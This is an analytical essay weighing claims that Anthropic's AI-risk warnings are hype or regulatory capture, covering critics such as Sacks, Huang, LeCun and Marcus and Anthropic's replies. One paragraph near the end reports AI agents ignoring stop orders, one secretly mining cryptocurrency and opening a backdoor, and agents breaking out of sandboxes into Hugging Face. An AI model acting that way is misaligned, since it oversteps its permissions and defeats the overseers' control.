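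Warnings about AI also provoked a powerful opponent of regulation. On 12 September, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei warned of bioterrorism and "serious economic disruption" and urged the industry to improve its models more slowly. Altman and Musk supported him. Two days later President Trump attacked him on his social network, Truth Social, using the phrase "a sick conspiracy" (Edelson, *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions*, 2026). Axios quoted Trump as saying that the only guardrail needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (*Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*, 2026). He also said that the industry was already regulated enough and that the United States had to keep its lead over China.

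Trump's remarks contain no argument about who would gain from rules, and calling something a conspiracy asserts an intention without giving evidence of it. The remarks still affect whether rules are likely to pass, because a president who thinks this way can veto a bill. Two months later, The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported that Democratic victories in the midterm elections and growing public concern had made safety legislation more likely.

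Companies that dislike strict rules have also lobbied. *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策*, by the Chinese journalist 李, summarises a letter that two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal, sent to Trump's officials in October 2026. Citing press reports, the senators describe a White House draft from May that would have required the government to test frontier models for 60 days, followed by 75 days of trials with limited users, and would have let it block models that posed unacceptable risks. Executives at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected, and the administration narrowed the scheme and made it voluntary. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Musk then reportedly complained to Trump, and the administration cut the testing window from 90 days to 30.

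The senators are political opponents of the administration and were relying on other people's reporting. If they are right about Anthropic, though, their account is hard to reconcile with either the charge that the company wants to burden its rivals with regulation or its own claim to want strong rules. Either aim would have been a good reason to welcome the May draft.

### What the rules would cost, and whom

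The Washington regulatory adviser Eric Miller made part of this case in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), a conservative commentary published in July. In June, Amodei had written that the most powerful AI systems might, perhaps relatively soon, resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than airplanes and cars. Miller accepts that AI policy needs discussion and says he is judging effects "regardless of Amodei's specific motivations". He draws a comparison with drug companies that design an approval process for generic medicines so expensive that none reaches the market.

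Miller says Amodei wants the government to be able to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests, which only rich companies could afford. Compliance rules also tend to grow complicated, and a ten-person start-up, unlike Anthropic, can't hire people to understand them.

If compliance cost $20 million a year, to use invented figures, it would take 4 per cent of revenue at a company that takes in $500 million and 0.04 per cent at one that takes in $50 billion. The same rule would be a hundred times heavier for the smaller company, relative to its revenue.

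Miller's ten-person start-up is a bad example, however, because Anthropic's proposals would exempt it. RedState gives a better one. By its account, the rules would cover a developer with more than $500 million in AI revenue or a research budget above $1 billion, with a further threshold for model training. In its example, a rival that has finally won enough business to compete must then find an outside evaluator, people to write risk reports and money for security, all of which Anthropic already has. So the exemption protects small companies while they stay small, but the rules apply once one of them starts to threaten the leaders. This seems to me the most persuasive part of the argument.

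But fixed costs are easier for larger companies to bear, and Anthropic is not the largest company in the field. Google and Meta can pay for auditors more easily than Anthropic, which by RedState's own figures had about $4.6 billion in revenue in 2025 and an operating loss of $8.06 billion. RedState also says the fines would depend on worldwide revenue, so Google or Meta would pay more than Anthropic for the same offence. Anthropic would have more practice, since it has already built much of its business around safety testing, but that advantage would shrink as competitors learn.

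The argument about open-weight models applies to developers of any size. A company that sells access to a closed model can withdraw it, change it or watch for misuse. A developer that has published a model's weights can do none of these things to the copies, so it could be impossible for it to comply with a rule that requires control after release. Miller quotes Amodei telling senators that open-source models were "going down a very dangerous path", and the French technologist Arnaud Bertrand paraphrasing him as "please, dear legislators, ban my competition". Miller argues that without open models, business customers would have to buy from companies like Anthropic.

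Wilcox (2026), a software engineer writing for the conservative outlet The Blaze after Anthropic's stock market listing in November, calls open-weight AI the company's "worst nightmare" for the same reason. Anthropic does have a commercial interest in restricting open models, and it would have one even if they were as dangerous as Amodei fears. How much the rules would restrict open models depends on how the rules are worded.

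Miller's last complaint, about export controls on chips, isn't part of this chain of argument. He argues that the 2022 controls pushed China into building a formidable chip industry of its own. If he is right, the controls failed, but they also created competitors, so they are a poor example of a plan to get rid of them.

Some critics on the left, including Wimbish and Dayen (2026) in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest that the real reason for wanting a slowdown could be how quickly Anthropic and OpenAI are burning money. A company in an expensive race might want everyone to slow down even if no rule ever passed. Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* points out that slower development could save billions of dollars in training costs but could also let rivals narrow Anthropic's lead.

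### What Sacks said in May 2025

Five months before his quarrel with Clark, Sacks had questioned Anthropic's motives to Jason Calacanis, his fellow host on the All-In podcast. Freedom Bunker quotes him as saying that Anthropic had a pattern of "trying to grab headlines" with the most sensational version of what might be a legitimate concern. His examples included its warnings about biological weapons and a forecast about jobs. Amodei had told Axios that month that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Sacks described a prediction that "something like 50%" of white-collar jobs would go, leaving out "entry-level" and so making the claim much larger.

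Sacks called superintelligence growing beyond human control and widespread job losses "legitimate things to worry about", but said that people were hyping them to a level for which there was "simply no evidence". He said they did so because there was "an agenda here that people should be concerned about".

He could be right about the hype whatever Anthropic's motives are. The agenda is a guess based on the exaggeration, which is weak evidence of motive because people also exaggerate when they are frightened. In the quoted remarks he doesn't say what the agenda is, and he doesn't mention fixed costs, start-ups or rules that keep out rivals. He and others added those points to the argument later.

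Sacks already held his White House post, which gave him a reason to discredit the people asking for restrictions. That incentive is as relevant to judging his guess about Anthropic as Anthropic's revenue is to judging its forecasts.

Sacks's later attacks partly conflict. In August 2026 he called the federal oversight Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI" that would become "pure regulatory capture". On 14 September he told CBS News that it made no sense for Amodei to run a frontier AI company if he thought frontier AI would end humanity, and that Amodei should explain how to make it safe or "step aside". The second objection applies only if Amodei believes his own warnings. If he does, Sacks has to drop part of the charge of fear-mongering, though the rules might still favour Anthropic.

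After Amodei published a second essay on 30 November, Sacks asked on X whether Amodei knew what his lobbyists had been pushing for. He contrasted Amodei's "high-minded words" with the "mercenary deeds" of Amodei's operatives. Comparing a company's lobbying with its public statements is a much better way to look for a motive than reading one into the tone of its warnings.

### Huang, Amodei and Nvidia

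Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, claimed in June 2025 that Amodei thinks AI is so dangerous that only Anthropic should build it. His claim is more personal than the argument about fixed costs because it attributes to Amodei a belief about his own company and a wish that follows from it.

Amodei replied on 30 July on *Big Technology*, a podcast by the journalist Alex Kantrowitz (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*). He described the accusation as being that he thinks he is the only one who can build AI safely "and therefore wants to control the entire industry". He called it "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard" and said he had never said anything like it. He also said he gets very angry when people call him a doomer. He said he wants AI to speed up medicine because his father died in 2006 of an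 illness whose cure rate rose from 50 per cent to roughly 95 per cent only three or four years later. He said he warns about the risks because the world could be so good "if we get everything right".

Amodei urged other companies to copy Anthropic's safety policies, describing a "race to the top" in which companies compete to build safer systems. He would be unlikely to do that if he wanted to be the only builder of AI, as Huang had suggested. Anthropic added that Amodei had never claimed that "only Anthropic" could build safe and powerful AI, and that the transparency standard he wanted would apply to Anthropic too. These points answer Huang, but Anthropic's policies could still benefit the company.

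Amodei came closest to the view Huang attributed to him, that only Anthropic should build AI, when he explained why he left OpenAI. He said that safety work fails unless a company's leaders are trustworthy and sincere, and that people who work for insincere leaders are "just contributing to something bad". That implies that some companies shouldn't be building AI under their present leaders, but not that only one company should.

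Nvidia's spokesperson then said that thousands of start-ups and developers in the company's ecosystem and in the open-source community were making AI safer, and that "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source" would stifle innovation and make AI "less safe and secure, and less democratic". This accusation is stronger than Huang's because it could be true even if Amodei had a modest opinion of his own company.

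In the same interview, Amodei called the debate about open source a "red herring" because large language models are opaque, so nobody can develop them openly the way programmers develop ordinary open-source software. He is right that downloading a model's weights doesn't explain how it works. But people can still run and modify the model without paying Anthropic, and this is the competition Nvidia was talking about. His reply therefore didn't address the part of the charge that matters most to developers of open models.

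Nvidia has plenty to gain from winning the argument, because it sells chips to anyone who runs a model and so does better with many developers than with a few. It also wants to sell to China, which Anthropic has been trying to stop for years. In its reply to Nvidia, Anthropic said it stood by its public submission in favour of export controls. In February 2026, after Trump had allowed limited sales of Nvidia's chips to China, Elizabeth Warren announced a bill with the Republican Jim Banks to ban the sale of certain AI chips there. She had met Amodei earlier that day, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026). In his essay of 30 November, Amodei backed three bills that would tighten export restrictions, including one that would require closer tracking of the Nvidia chips that buyers take abroad.

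Anthropic also has an interest in these controls, which would slow Chinese developers, whose models compete with Claude. On this issue, each company's stated principles match its commercial interests almost perfectly, so it is hard to judge either company's sincerity from its position.

### Moreno's letter

Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, wrote to Amodei on 5 October 2026, as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. He said he didn't understand how Amodei could ask Americans to invest their savings in Anthropic while warning them that "your product could ultimately lead to their extinction" (Stan 2026, *‘Panic-inducing’*). Moreno's office called this hypocrisy in a press release carried by Targeted News Service.

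In his letter, Moreno collects alarming statements by people connected with Anthropic. He cites Coxon's remark that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" and Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 per cent chance that AI kills all humans within a decade. He quotes Amodei telling CNN that he agreed with Coxon on far more than he disagreed, and adds that Amodei has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. Moreno concludes that Amodei's instinct is to "wreak havoc" on public discussion. He complains that such talk doesn't tell Americans how the technology can defend them against the threats it creates, and urges Amodei to say more about national security and better lives.

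This is a charge of inconsistency and panic, and it doesn't depend on any step in the argument that Anthropic raises alarm to gain an advantage. It may even count against some of those steps. Moreno's question has force only if a warning of extinction should put investors off, whereas critics who accuse Anthropic of hype usually think such warnings make its shares more attractive. RedState offers a way to hold both views, because it suspects that the "doom talk" moves the conversation away from Anthropic's losses. That is possible, but RedState gives no evidence that investors stopped looking at the losses.

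The inconsistency is weaker than it sounds, because someone who sees a one in four chance of a terrible outcome also sees a three in four chance of avoiding it, and may hope that his company improves the odds. It is fair to ask whether anyone should take that gamble with other people's lives, but that question is mainly about building the technology, not selling shares. A company that offers shares to the public also has to tell buyers about serious risks. Anthropic did so in its S-1, its filing with the securities regulator, warning that its advanced models could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". If Anthropic had followed Moreno's advice and dwelt on the benefits in that filing, its investors would have had much stronger grounds for complaint.

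Warren put a similar question to Amodei in a letter later that month, but she took the warnings as a reason to look harder at the company, while Moreno took them as a reason for its chief executive to talk differently. Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Warren Warns AI Giant Could Leave Americans Holding* reports that she wanted greater scrutiny of the risks before Anthropic went public, partly because index funds would soon make millions of Americans shareholders. Politics probably explains part of the difference. Moreno's party was defending its majorities in Congress that autumn and its president had promised not to slow AI down, while Warren had long wanted tighter control of large companies.

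Moreno was far from alone among politicians. Dir.bg's *Вашингтон към лидерите на ИИ индустрията*, a Bulgarian account of Axios reporting, says that even lawmakers who favour AI had grown tired of executives who promise universal prosperity and then warn of human extinction. It cites Senator John Curtis, who said he could hardly imagine a group more detached from the lives of ordinary Americans. Their irritation is understandable and gives executives a reason to explain themselves better, but it has little bearing on whether the danger is real or whether Anthropic profits from describing it.

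### The separate quarrel with the Pentagon

Anthropic also had a separate dispute with the Trump administration in 2026, over military use of Claude. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense wanted to use them without restrictions, and the administration designated the company a supply chain risk. *Warner Leads Colleagues in Pressing for Answers on AI Companies’ Engagements* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, called the designation unprecedented.

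That argument was about a supplier's terms for selling to one customer. It didn't depend on forecasts, the costs of regulation or open-weight models, and the designation is no evidence that Anthropic's warnings were a bid for advantage. The company's refusal doesn't clear it of the charge either, since a firm could turn down a military contract and still want rules that hurt its rivals. Relations with the White House had reportedly improved after Amodei visited in April to discuss working together, but The American Bazaar (2026) reported in June that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had refused Anthropic's request to reconsider the designation.

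## The case that the forecasts are hype: LeCun, Marcus and other sceptics

Yann LeCun, Gary Marcus and several writers on the left think Amodei's forecasts are wrong, and they point to what the forecasters gain to explain why intelligent people keep making them. The charge that Anthropic wants rules that hurt its rivals is different, because someone could accept all of the forecasts and still believe it.

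The sceptics' case combines two claims. The technical one is that large language models, the kind of AI behind Claude and ChatGPT, won't reach human-level intelligence just by being made bigger and trained on more data. The claim about motive is that executives predict superhuman AI, and warn about it, to advertise what they sell. LeCun made both claims in one sentence, in remarks that HEC Paris, a French business school, reported while he was at Meta. He said that nobody will reach human intelligence by training AI on text alone, "despite what people with financial interests claim".

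The technical claim supports the charge about motive only if the method plainly can't work. In that case, someone who knows it as well as Amodei ought to see that, and if he still predicts success, he must have another reason, most obviously money. But experts disagree about whether it can work. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. According to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he is the only one of the three who isn't deeply worried about AI's risks. Hinton wants to slow the technology down, so he is unlikely to be advertising it. Even if LeCun is right, Amodei could be making the same honest mistake as Hinton.

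### Why LeCun expects language models to fall short

LeCun mainly objects that language models can talk about the world without knowing how it works. In the lecture described in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he said that AI needs a "world model", a system that predicts how an action would change the present state of the world. A person who sees a glass near the edge of a table can picture what a nudge would do. A machine with this ability could plan by predicting the results of actions before taking them. Today's systems can't do this, he said, but companies are turning them into agents that act anyway, which "might be dangerous".

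He also says that language models lack lasting memory and cannot plan or reason. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said that AI should be safe by design, whereas companies make language models safe by fine-tuning, which is further training after the main training.

Another of his arguments, made at HEC Paris, is that a four-year-old has taken in more data through the eyes than the largest language models have taken in as text. This shows that text leaves out a great deal, but the amount of visual data is a poor measure of how much there is to learn from it, because most of what a child sees in one second is the same as in the second before.

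Amodei has described powerful AI as a "country of geniuses" in a data centre. In March 2025, on the Big Technology Podcast, LeCun called this idea "complete BS" and said there was "absolutely no way" it would happen. At Brown a year later he again said "complete BS", this time about an industry that had invested hundreds of billions of dollars on the assumption that language models would reach human level. He estimated that within five years, at the very best, researchers might be convinced that they were on a good path.

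Some experimental evidence supports LeCun. Meta researchers built V-JEPA, a model that learns intuitive physics by watching videos. It showed a much better grasp of physics than Google's Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen, with far less training data, according to The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split*. The researchers were LeCun's colleagues, but they tested the ability he says is missing, and compared V-JEPA with models that handle images as well as text.

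"Text alone" and "just scaling up" describe a narrower plan than the one AI companies are following, so LeCun could be right about both while the same companies reach powerful AI by adding other methods. In November 2026 the research firm METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast on certain benchmarks as a year earlier. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) reports that extra computing power couldn't explain the acceleration, and that AI had become better at helping Anthropic improve its models. This suggests that progress could continue even if pure scaling reaches a limit, though it doesn't refute LeCun, since a benchmark can miss the abilities he cares about.

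In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun said that AI only replays knowledge that humans have accumulated, except in mathematics and software development, as 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. This concession matters more than he seems to think. A system that is good at software could break into computers or help to build its successor without knowing what happens to a nudged glass, and some of the dangers that Amodei and Clark describe require only skill with software.

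LeCun now has a financial stake in his claim that language models are a dead end. After leaving Meta he founded AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion to build world models, so the claim is close to being his company's sales pitch. *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) makes clear that he was describing his own product when he said in Seoul that industry needs AI that understands the physical world. He held his view of language models long before he had the company, and was telling students not to work on them in 2024. But Amodei also believed in scale before he had a company of his own.

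Brown University's account of the lecture presents AMI's fundraising as a sign that investors are coming round to LeCun's view. By that measure, though, the other side has far more support, with hundreds of billions invested compared with AMI's billion.

### LeCun's dilemma

In June 2025 someone on Threads, Meta's social network, asked LeCun whether Amodei was an "AI Doomer", an "AI Hyper" or both. LeCun replied that Amodei was a doomer but kept working on AGI, which could mean only one of two things. Either Amodei was "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt", or he had a "huge superiority complex" and thought only he was enlightened enough to have AI, while the masses were too stupid or immoral for it. LeCun added that Amodei was "deluded about the dangers and power of current AI systems".

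A third explanation is possible, because a person might think that AI is dangerous, that other people will build it whatever he does, and that a careful company at the front is better than none. Hinton described this option in Channel 4 News' *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, when he asked whether people should join a company that worries more about safety "in the hope they get there first", or try to slow everyone down. He would slow everyone down, and he isn't persuaded by the argument that Anthropic must carry on in case China wins. But he treats the choice as a serious one that an honest person could get wrong.

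The option depends on three beliefs that might be false: that others will build the technology anyway, that Anthropic is more careful than they are, and that its caution does more good than its contribution to the race does harm. The second belief looks a little like the superiority complex LeCun alleges. But thinking you are more careful than four or five competitors is far more modest than thinking nobody else deserves the technology. Many surgeons believe they are more careful than their colleagues, and that belief is sometimes correct.

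In Mother Jones' *Anthropic goes public. AI might go pop* (2026), the journalist Jacob Ward, a long-standing critic of the industry, says he had failed to grasp how "near-religious" AI's leaders would be about the utopia they expect. By his account, they will openly say that the technology could wreck the labour market or even kill people, and that it will be worth it. Such a leader would be sincere about the danger, though building the technology anyway may be worse than lying about it.

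LeCun's remark about delusion also conflicts with half of his own dilemma. If Amodei is deluded about how dangerous AI is, then he believes his warnings and isn't inventing them. Since then LeCun has mostly favoured delusion as the explanation. In April 2026, when Anthropic withheld its Mythos model over cybersecurity concerns, he called the episode "BS from self-delusion". In the October interview with Forlini he called Amodei "completely deluded" and "crazy". He blamed effective altruism, a philanthropic movement concerned with risks from AI, for "paranoia" inside the AI labs. He also pointed out that Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded one of the movement's main funders. Amodei denies being an adherent. Even if he were one, the family connection might explain where he got his beliefs, but it wouldn't show that they were false.

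Then, on 22 November, LeCun again accused Amodei of acting strategically. He wrote on X that Amodei's "spiel since GPT-2" had always been to hype the dangers so that open models would become illegal and Amodei "would stay in control". He compared this to the Ottoman Empire banning the printing press for Arabic, and called it "medieval obscurantism". In the comments underneath, according to 凤凰网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026), a Chinese news report, he described the people around Amodei as a messianic cult that wants to save humanity from itself. Amodei could be both a schemer and a cultist if he sincerely believes that humanity will be safe only while he is in charge. But that belief is the superiority complex again, and LeCun needs evidence for it.

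The post offered very little support for the charge. LeCun was reacting to a clip of Amodei's testimony to a Senate subcommittee in July 2023, in which Amodei said that a company that releases a model in an uncontrolled way can no longer monitor its use or withdraw it. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* records that Amodei also told the hearing that open source was beneficial in most scientific fields and that the open models of the time posed relatively limited risks. If he had been hyping the dangers to get open models banned, he would probably have left out both points. NDTV also notes that historians question parts of the story about the Ottoman ban.

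GPT-2 supports LeCun a little better. 凤凰网 reports that in a test by Cornell researchers, the version OpenAI released in August 2019 scored 6.72 out of 10 for credibility, and the full model, which OpenAI was still holding back, scored 6.91. By then, holding back the full model was achieving almost nothing. But OpenAI published it that November, while Amodei still worked there, which would be an odd thing to do at the start of a campaign against open models.

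### Whether Amodei can forecast jobs

In April 2026 LeCun attacked Amodei's competence to forecast the effect of AI on jobs, not his motives. He wrote that Amodei "knows absolutely nothing about the effects of technological revolutions on the labour market". He told people to listen to economists who had spent their careers on the subject, rather than to Amodei, Altman, Bengio, Hinton "or me". Business Today's *‘Dario is wrong, knows absolutely nothing...’* (2026) reports that when someone pointed out that Amodei's remarks came from an old interview, LeCun said they were "still wrong, destructive, and dangerous".

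This is good advice, and critics rarely include themselves in it. But he doesn't quite follow it. If he is no judge of the labour market, he can say that Amodei's forecast is unsupported, but he needs an economist to tell him that it is wrong. Less than three weeks earlier, at Brown, he had made a small labour-market judgement of his own when he reassured students that demand for advanced degrees was rising.

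The forecast that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years also has two parts. Amodei is as well placed as anyone to judge what AI will be able to do, but LeCun is right that running an AI company gives him no special knowledge of how quickly employers will use it or what new work will appear.

### Marcus on doom as a kind of hype

Marcus has a different reason for doubting the forecasts. In a commentary for Fortune (2025) he traced the industry's confidence to a 2020 OpenAI paper on "scaling laws", which reported that performance followed a power law in model size, data and computing power. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in an input cuts the error by the same proportion, and the paper found that some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Marcus says he always knew the trend couldn't last, and that the field was furious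 when he said so. The curves measure how well a model predicts text, and don't show whether a machine that keeps improving at this will eventually become as capable as a person.

Marcus set out his argument about motive in *There are no heroes in commercial AI*, a newsletter post published soon after Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon. He praises Amodei for refusing to give way on mass surveillance and on military targeting with no human involved, but thinks he otherwise follows Sam Altman's playbook. Marcus calls apocalyptic talk "a special case of hype" and reads it as a request for more money to build the frightening thing faster.

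Warnings of danger could help sell AI, because an investor who hears that a machine might end civilisation may conclude that it can also do ordinary office work. But the investor has to believe in the power and dismiss the danger, and an executive who only wanted to sell the power could leave the danger out, as many do. Marcus has a stronger case against the boasts that don't involve catastrophe. He cites a claim that AI could double the human lifespan within a decade, which he says is plainly absurd to anyone who has thought about clinical trials. He also cites a claim that AI would soon outdo Nobel Prize winners across most of science, on which he offered Amodei a million-dollar bet and got no answer. He calls such claims "ludicrous, at best" and "plain dishonest, at worst", so he too leaves open whether they are sincere.

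Then he asks whether an honest person who thought his technology might destroy society would race to build it faster. LeCun poses the same dilemma, but the word "race" makes Marcus's version harder to answer. The belief that others will build AI anyway is a reason to be among the leaders, but a weaker reason to hurry, or to sell software agents that Marcus calls unreliable and "extremely difficult to secure". He also says that Anthropic went back on its core safety pledge in February 2026. Such evidence of what the company does is worth more than any inference about the motives behind its warnings.

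People who take the warnings seriously have also noticed a mismatch between Amodei's forecasts and his policy proposals. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* objected that he expected powerful AI within one or two years but wanted to begin with transparency laws and add binding rules later. Nearly three years passed between the release of ChatGPT and the passage of SB 53, California's modest transparency law, so on Amodei's timeline there might be no time for binding rules. Marcus takes this sort of gap as a sign that Amodei may not mean what he says, while Transformer concluded that he should ask for more. In June 2026 he did, proposing that governments should be able to block dangerous models.

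Marcus also has a personal stake in the dispute. He has staked his reputation on the limits of language models, and he says that Anthropic "ripped off" some of his books to train its models. In *Just say no to Anthropic's IPO* (Marcus, 2026) he told readers that he personally wouldn't buy shares in a company that had almost never made a profit and had nearly $900 billion in future liabilities. He granted that the company's filing was candid about these problems "to some degree", though he sees the main job of the people behind it as raising money through hype.

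But he thinks AI needs regulating even though he also thinks Amodei exaggerates, and that combination doesn't fit the officials' version of the charge. In 2023 he was among those who wanted regulation, though he worried that bad rules would entrench the big companies.

### A new god

In June 2026, just after Amodei published his proposals for regulation, The New Republic, a left-leaning American magazine, carried an essay by a climate reporter who found them "eerily familiar". In 2015 Shell, Saudi Aramco and other oil companies announced their support for a global climate agreement, and many backed a worldwide carbon tax that nobody had a practical way to introduce. They kept lobbying against laws they disliked. A company gives up nothing by supporting a rule that will never pass, and the reporter doubts that Amodei's better ideas will pass while Trump is president.

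The essay admits that the parallel has limits. Oil companies spent years playing down the harm their products did, whereas Amodei and Altman have been among the loudest people describing the harm from theirs. The essay also allows that Amodei may believe his "scary stories", but argues that they serve him either way, because if only he and Altman understand the awesome powers of their machines, nobody else seems qualified to regulate them. It says executives have a business reason to avoid discussing the middle ground between utopia and extinction, which includes automated office jobs, better medicines, cleverer scams and children who never learn to read properly. The essay treats these changes as serious but says they "do not add up to a new god".

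The part about who is qualified doesn't fit Amodei's proposals very well, since he was asking for outside testing and auditing, and for a government with the power to overrule him. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he also criticises people who talked about AI risk in 2023 and 2024 in terms reminiscent of religion or science fiction, and who demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it. His complaint about language would fairly apply to Clark's phrase "real and mysterious creature".

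Dejan Grba, an artist and scholar, makes an academic version of the charge in *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025). He says that talk of existential risk serves the AI industry "intentionally or coincidentally", so his argument doesn't depend on anyone lying. Leading companies argue that not everyone can be trusted with AGI and that only prominent firms with strong internal controls should have a licence to build it, but those firms work largely in secret, so outsiders can't check the controls. He argues that we should question the ethics of engineers who say their own product is unsafe, but that they get credit for having a conscience instead.

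Much of his paper concerns science fiction, cryptocurrency fraud and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and has no bearing on Anthropic. But he points out that nobody has a precise definition of intelligence, and that the arrival of AGI would be a unique event, so forecasters have no earlier cases against which to calibrate their predictions. That counts equally against Amodei's confidence and LeCun's statement that he isn't worried "at all".

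Writers on the left also say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that are already here. The National Memo's *No Brakes! Anthropic Speeding Toward IPO As The World Awaits AI Disaster* gives an example from the American blockade of Iran. A Navy AI system reported that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for Iran's nuclear programme, and helicopters were already in the air to board it when someone checked the information and called them back. The commentary says incidents like this should concern people more than "science fiction fantasies", though it concedes that the chance of extinction isn't zero. It offers no evidence that worrying about one danger makes people neglect the other.

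### Where the sceptics disagree

The sceptics disagree about whether warnings of AI doom are good for business. Marcus thinks they bring in money. LeCun told Forlini that executives who say AI can kill us all are running "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", one that terrifies the public and damages the whole industry. They could both be right if the same warning frightens voters and excites investors. But if the warnings are terrible marketing, Amodei can profit from them mainly through the laws they produce, so LeCun's case about motive depends almost entirely on regulation.

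LeCun and Marcus also disagree about what AI agents have done. Marcus collects reports of agents that ignored orders to stop, including one that an Alibaba research team caught secretly mining cryptocurrency and opening a hidden backdoor, though nobody had told it to. LeCun says that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", and he blames the badly designed sandboxes, the sealed environments that should have held them. Marcus's examples are small cases of the same thing he accuses Amodei of hyping.

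The officials don't all agree with LeCun on this question either. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent sounded like him when he called the Hugging Face incident the responsibility of OpenAI's management. But in May 2025 Sacks had called superintelligence beyond human control a legitimate worry, whereas LeCun calls AI taking over the world science fiction. In Seoul LeCun also reassured his audience that companies can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, although he had earlier listed the models' reliance on fine-tuning as a defect.

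The sceptics disagree most about what to do. LeCun opposes slowing AI down and fears regulatory capture more than extinction, according to De Agostini (2026) in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*. That position suits the administration well. The New Republic wants stringent regulation of Anthropic and OpenAI, and suspects Amodei of seeking regulation that leaves his business intact. Sacks mocked Amodei's proposals as a "DMV for AI".

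LeCun has also warned about AI himself. In 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the concentration of power through proprietary AI was "a much bigger danger than everything else" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He favours open models as the remedy, a position that also suited Meta, his employer at the time.

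## How Anthropic answers

LeCun and Marcus ask how an honest man could warn that AI may be catastrophic and then build it. Anthropic's leaders have answered in essays, interviews and posts on X. They say the dangers are real and that the public deserves a plain account of them. They also say a person can warn about AI and still be hopeful about it, and that a company has to build the technology to influence how others build it.

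### Why Amodei talks about danger

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024, is mostly about the good that powerful AI could do. He begins by complaining that people take him for a pessimist because he talks so much about risks. He says he concentrates on risks because he thinks they are the only obstacle to a very good future for humanity.

He then explains why he had mostly avoided grand talk about the benefits. Market forces will probably bring about many of them whatever he says, whereas the risks depend much more on what people do now, so he thought his effort would make more difference to the risks. He also didn't want to sound like a propagandist for his own product. He dislikes it when executives talk like prophets leading people to salvation, and he thinks much writing about a world with powerful AI reads like "a fantasy for a narrow subculture".

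The point about effort is the most useful because it explains how an optimist could spend most of his time on danger. A doctor may spend most of an appointment on a drug's side effects and still think the drug is excellent. But Amodei concluded that he had to describe a good future too, because "Fear is one kind of motivator, but it's not enough". He was arguing for more hope, though a critic could quote the first half of that sentence as an admission that he uses fear.

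In January 2026 Amodei returned to AI's dangers in *The Adolescence of Technology*, writing that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it was deeply unclear whether its institutions were mature enough to use it. Axios reported that he wrote the essay to jar people and start a public debate, because he thought governments, technology companies and the public were vastly underestimating what could go wrong.

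Trying to alarm people is fear-mongering only if the evidence doesn't justify the alarm. Amodei says Anthropic has been careful about this. Lawfare, a publication about law and national security, quotes his statement that the company "cautiously advocated for a judicious and evidence-based approach", whether or not the subject was politically popular. This is Anthropic's description of itself, and its accuracy depends on whether the evidence supported each warning.

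When Amodei answered Huang's accusation in July 2025, he also claimed that he and Anthropic had often described AI's benefits better than people who call themselves optimists or accelerationists. Asked whether his urgency came from expecting powerful AI sooner than most people do, he said such things were very hard to predict, "particularly on the societal side", according to The Singju Post's transcript. Short quotations of his forecasts usually omit this caveat.

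Clark has also argued for AI's benefits. In *Anthropic Co-Founder*, an interview for the libertarian magazine Reason, Gillespie (2026) asked him for AI's biggest selling point. Clark described a nearly free expert teacher for anyone who wants one, and software that takes over back-office work. He gave the example of the maker of the drug Ozempic, which had used Anthropic's help to cut the processing and formatting of clinical trial results from about two months to a week. If the figure is right, that is a real gain, though it is in handling trial results rather than discovering drugs.

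### Building it in order to influence it

None of this explains why Anthropic builds frontier models, since a research institute could warn about AI and praise it without training any. The company's reason is the one Hinton described, that others will build powerful AI anyway, so a careful company should be among the leaders. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, a long statement of how the model should behave, calls this a "calculated bet". A Big Technology profile of Amodei, based on more than two dozen interviews with him and people who know him, says he hopes Anthropic's growth will help him influence the industry's direction.

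There is some evidence that it has. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied the development of more capable models to stronger safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable policies within nine months. They might have done so anyway, because the British government was asking AI companies for safety policies that autumn. If competitors do copy Anthropic when it is strict, they may also copy it when it relaxes, as Marcus complains it did in February 2026.

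Another difficulty is that acting on the bet means doing almost everything an ordinary ambitious company would do. More customers, more revenue and bigger models all increase Anthropic's influence, so its growth is consistent with both the defence and the accusation.

### Baker's story and Sacks's queue

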